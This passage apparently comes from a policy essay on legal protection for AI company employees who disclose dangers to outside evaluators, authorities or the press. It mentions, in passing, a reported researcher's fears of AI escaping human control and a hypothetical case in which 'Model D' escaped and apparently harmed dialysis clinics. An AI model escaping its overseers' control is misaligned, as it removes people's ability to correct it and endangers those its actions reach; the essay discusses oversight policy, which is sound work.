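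Disclosures to outside evaluators are more difficult because a company needs to know that a researcher's private messages to someone at another organisation do not contain its trade secrets, and it cannot rely on the researcher's word. But the company has already trusted its chosen evaluators with some sensitive information. Legislators could add those evaluators to the list of recipients, provided that the evaluators kept what they learned confidential and employees used an agreed channel. An employee in Korbak's position would then be protected if they told METR about a danger, and OpenAI could still discipline anyone who shared secrets outside that channel.

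The case for excluding disclosures to the press is stronger, because a published warning can reveal a company's methods and help others reproduce a dangerous ability. Even Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States. They call such protection unprecedented there, but Chambers's newspaper interview was protected. However, the federal law she used does not protect public disclosure of classified information or of anything that a statute specifically requires to be secret. Her employer was also a police force, which has few trade secrets to lose compared with an AI company.

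Public warnings can also prompt action that a confidential letter might not. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher went public with fears about AI escaping human control. A possible compromise is to borrow the part of the EU's rule that lets someone who has reported to the authorities go public if the authorities do not respond appropriately in time. An American version could require the employee to leave out technical details that would help an attacker. She could then tell a newspaper that the Attorney General had ignored her report about the dialysis clinics, without explaining how Model D escaped.
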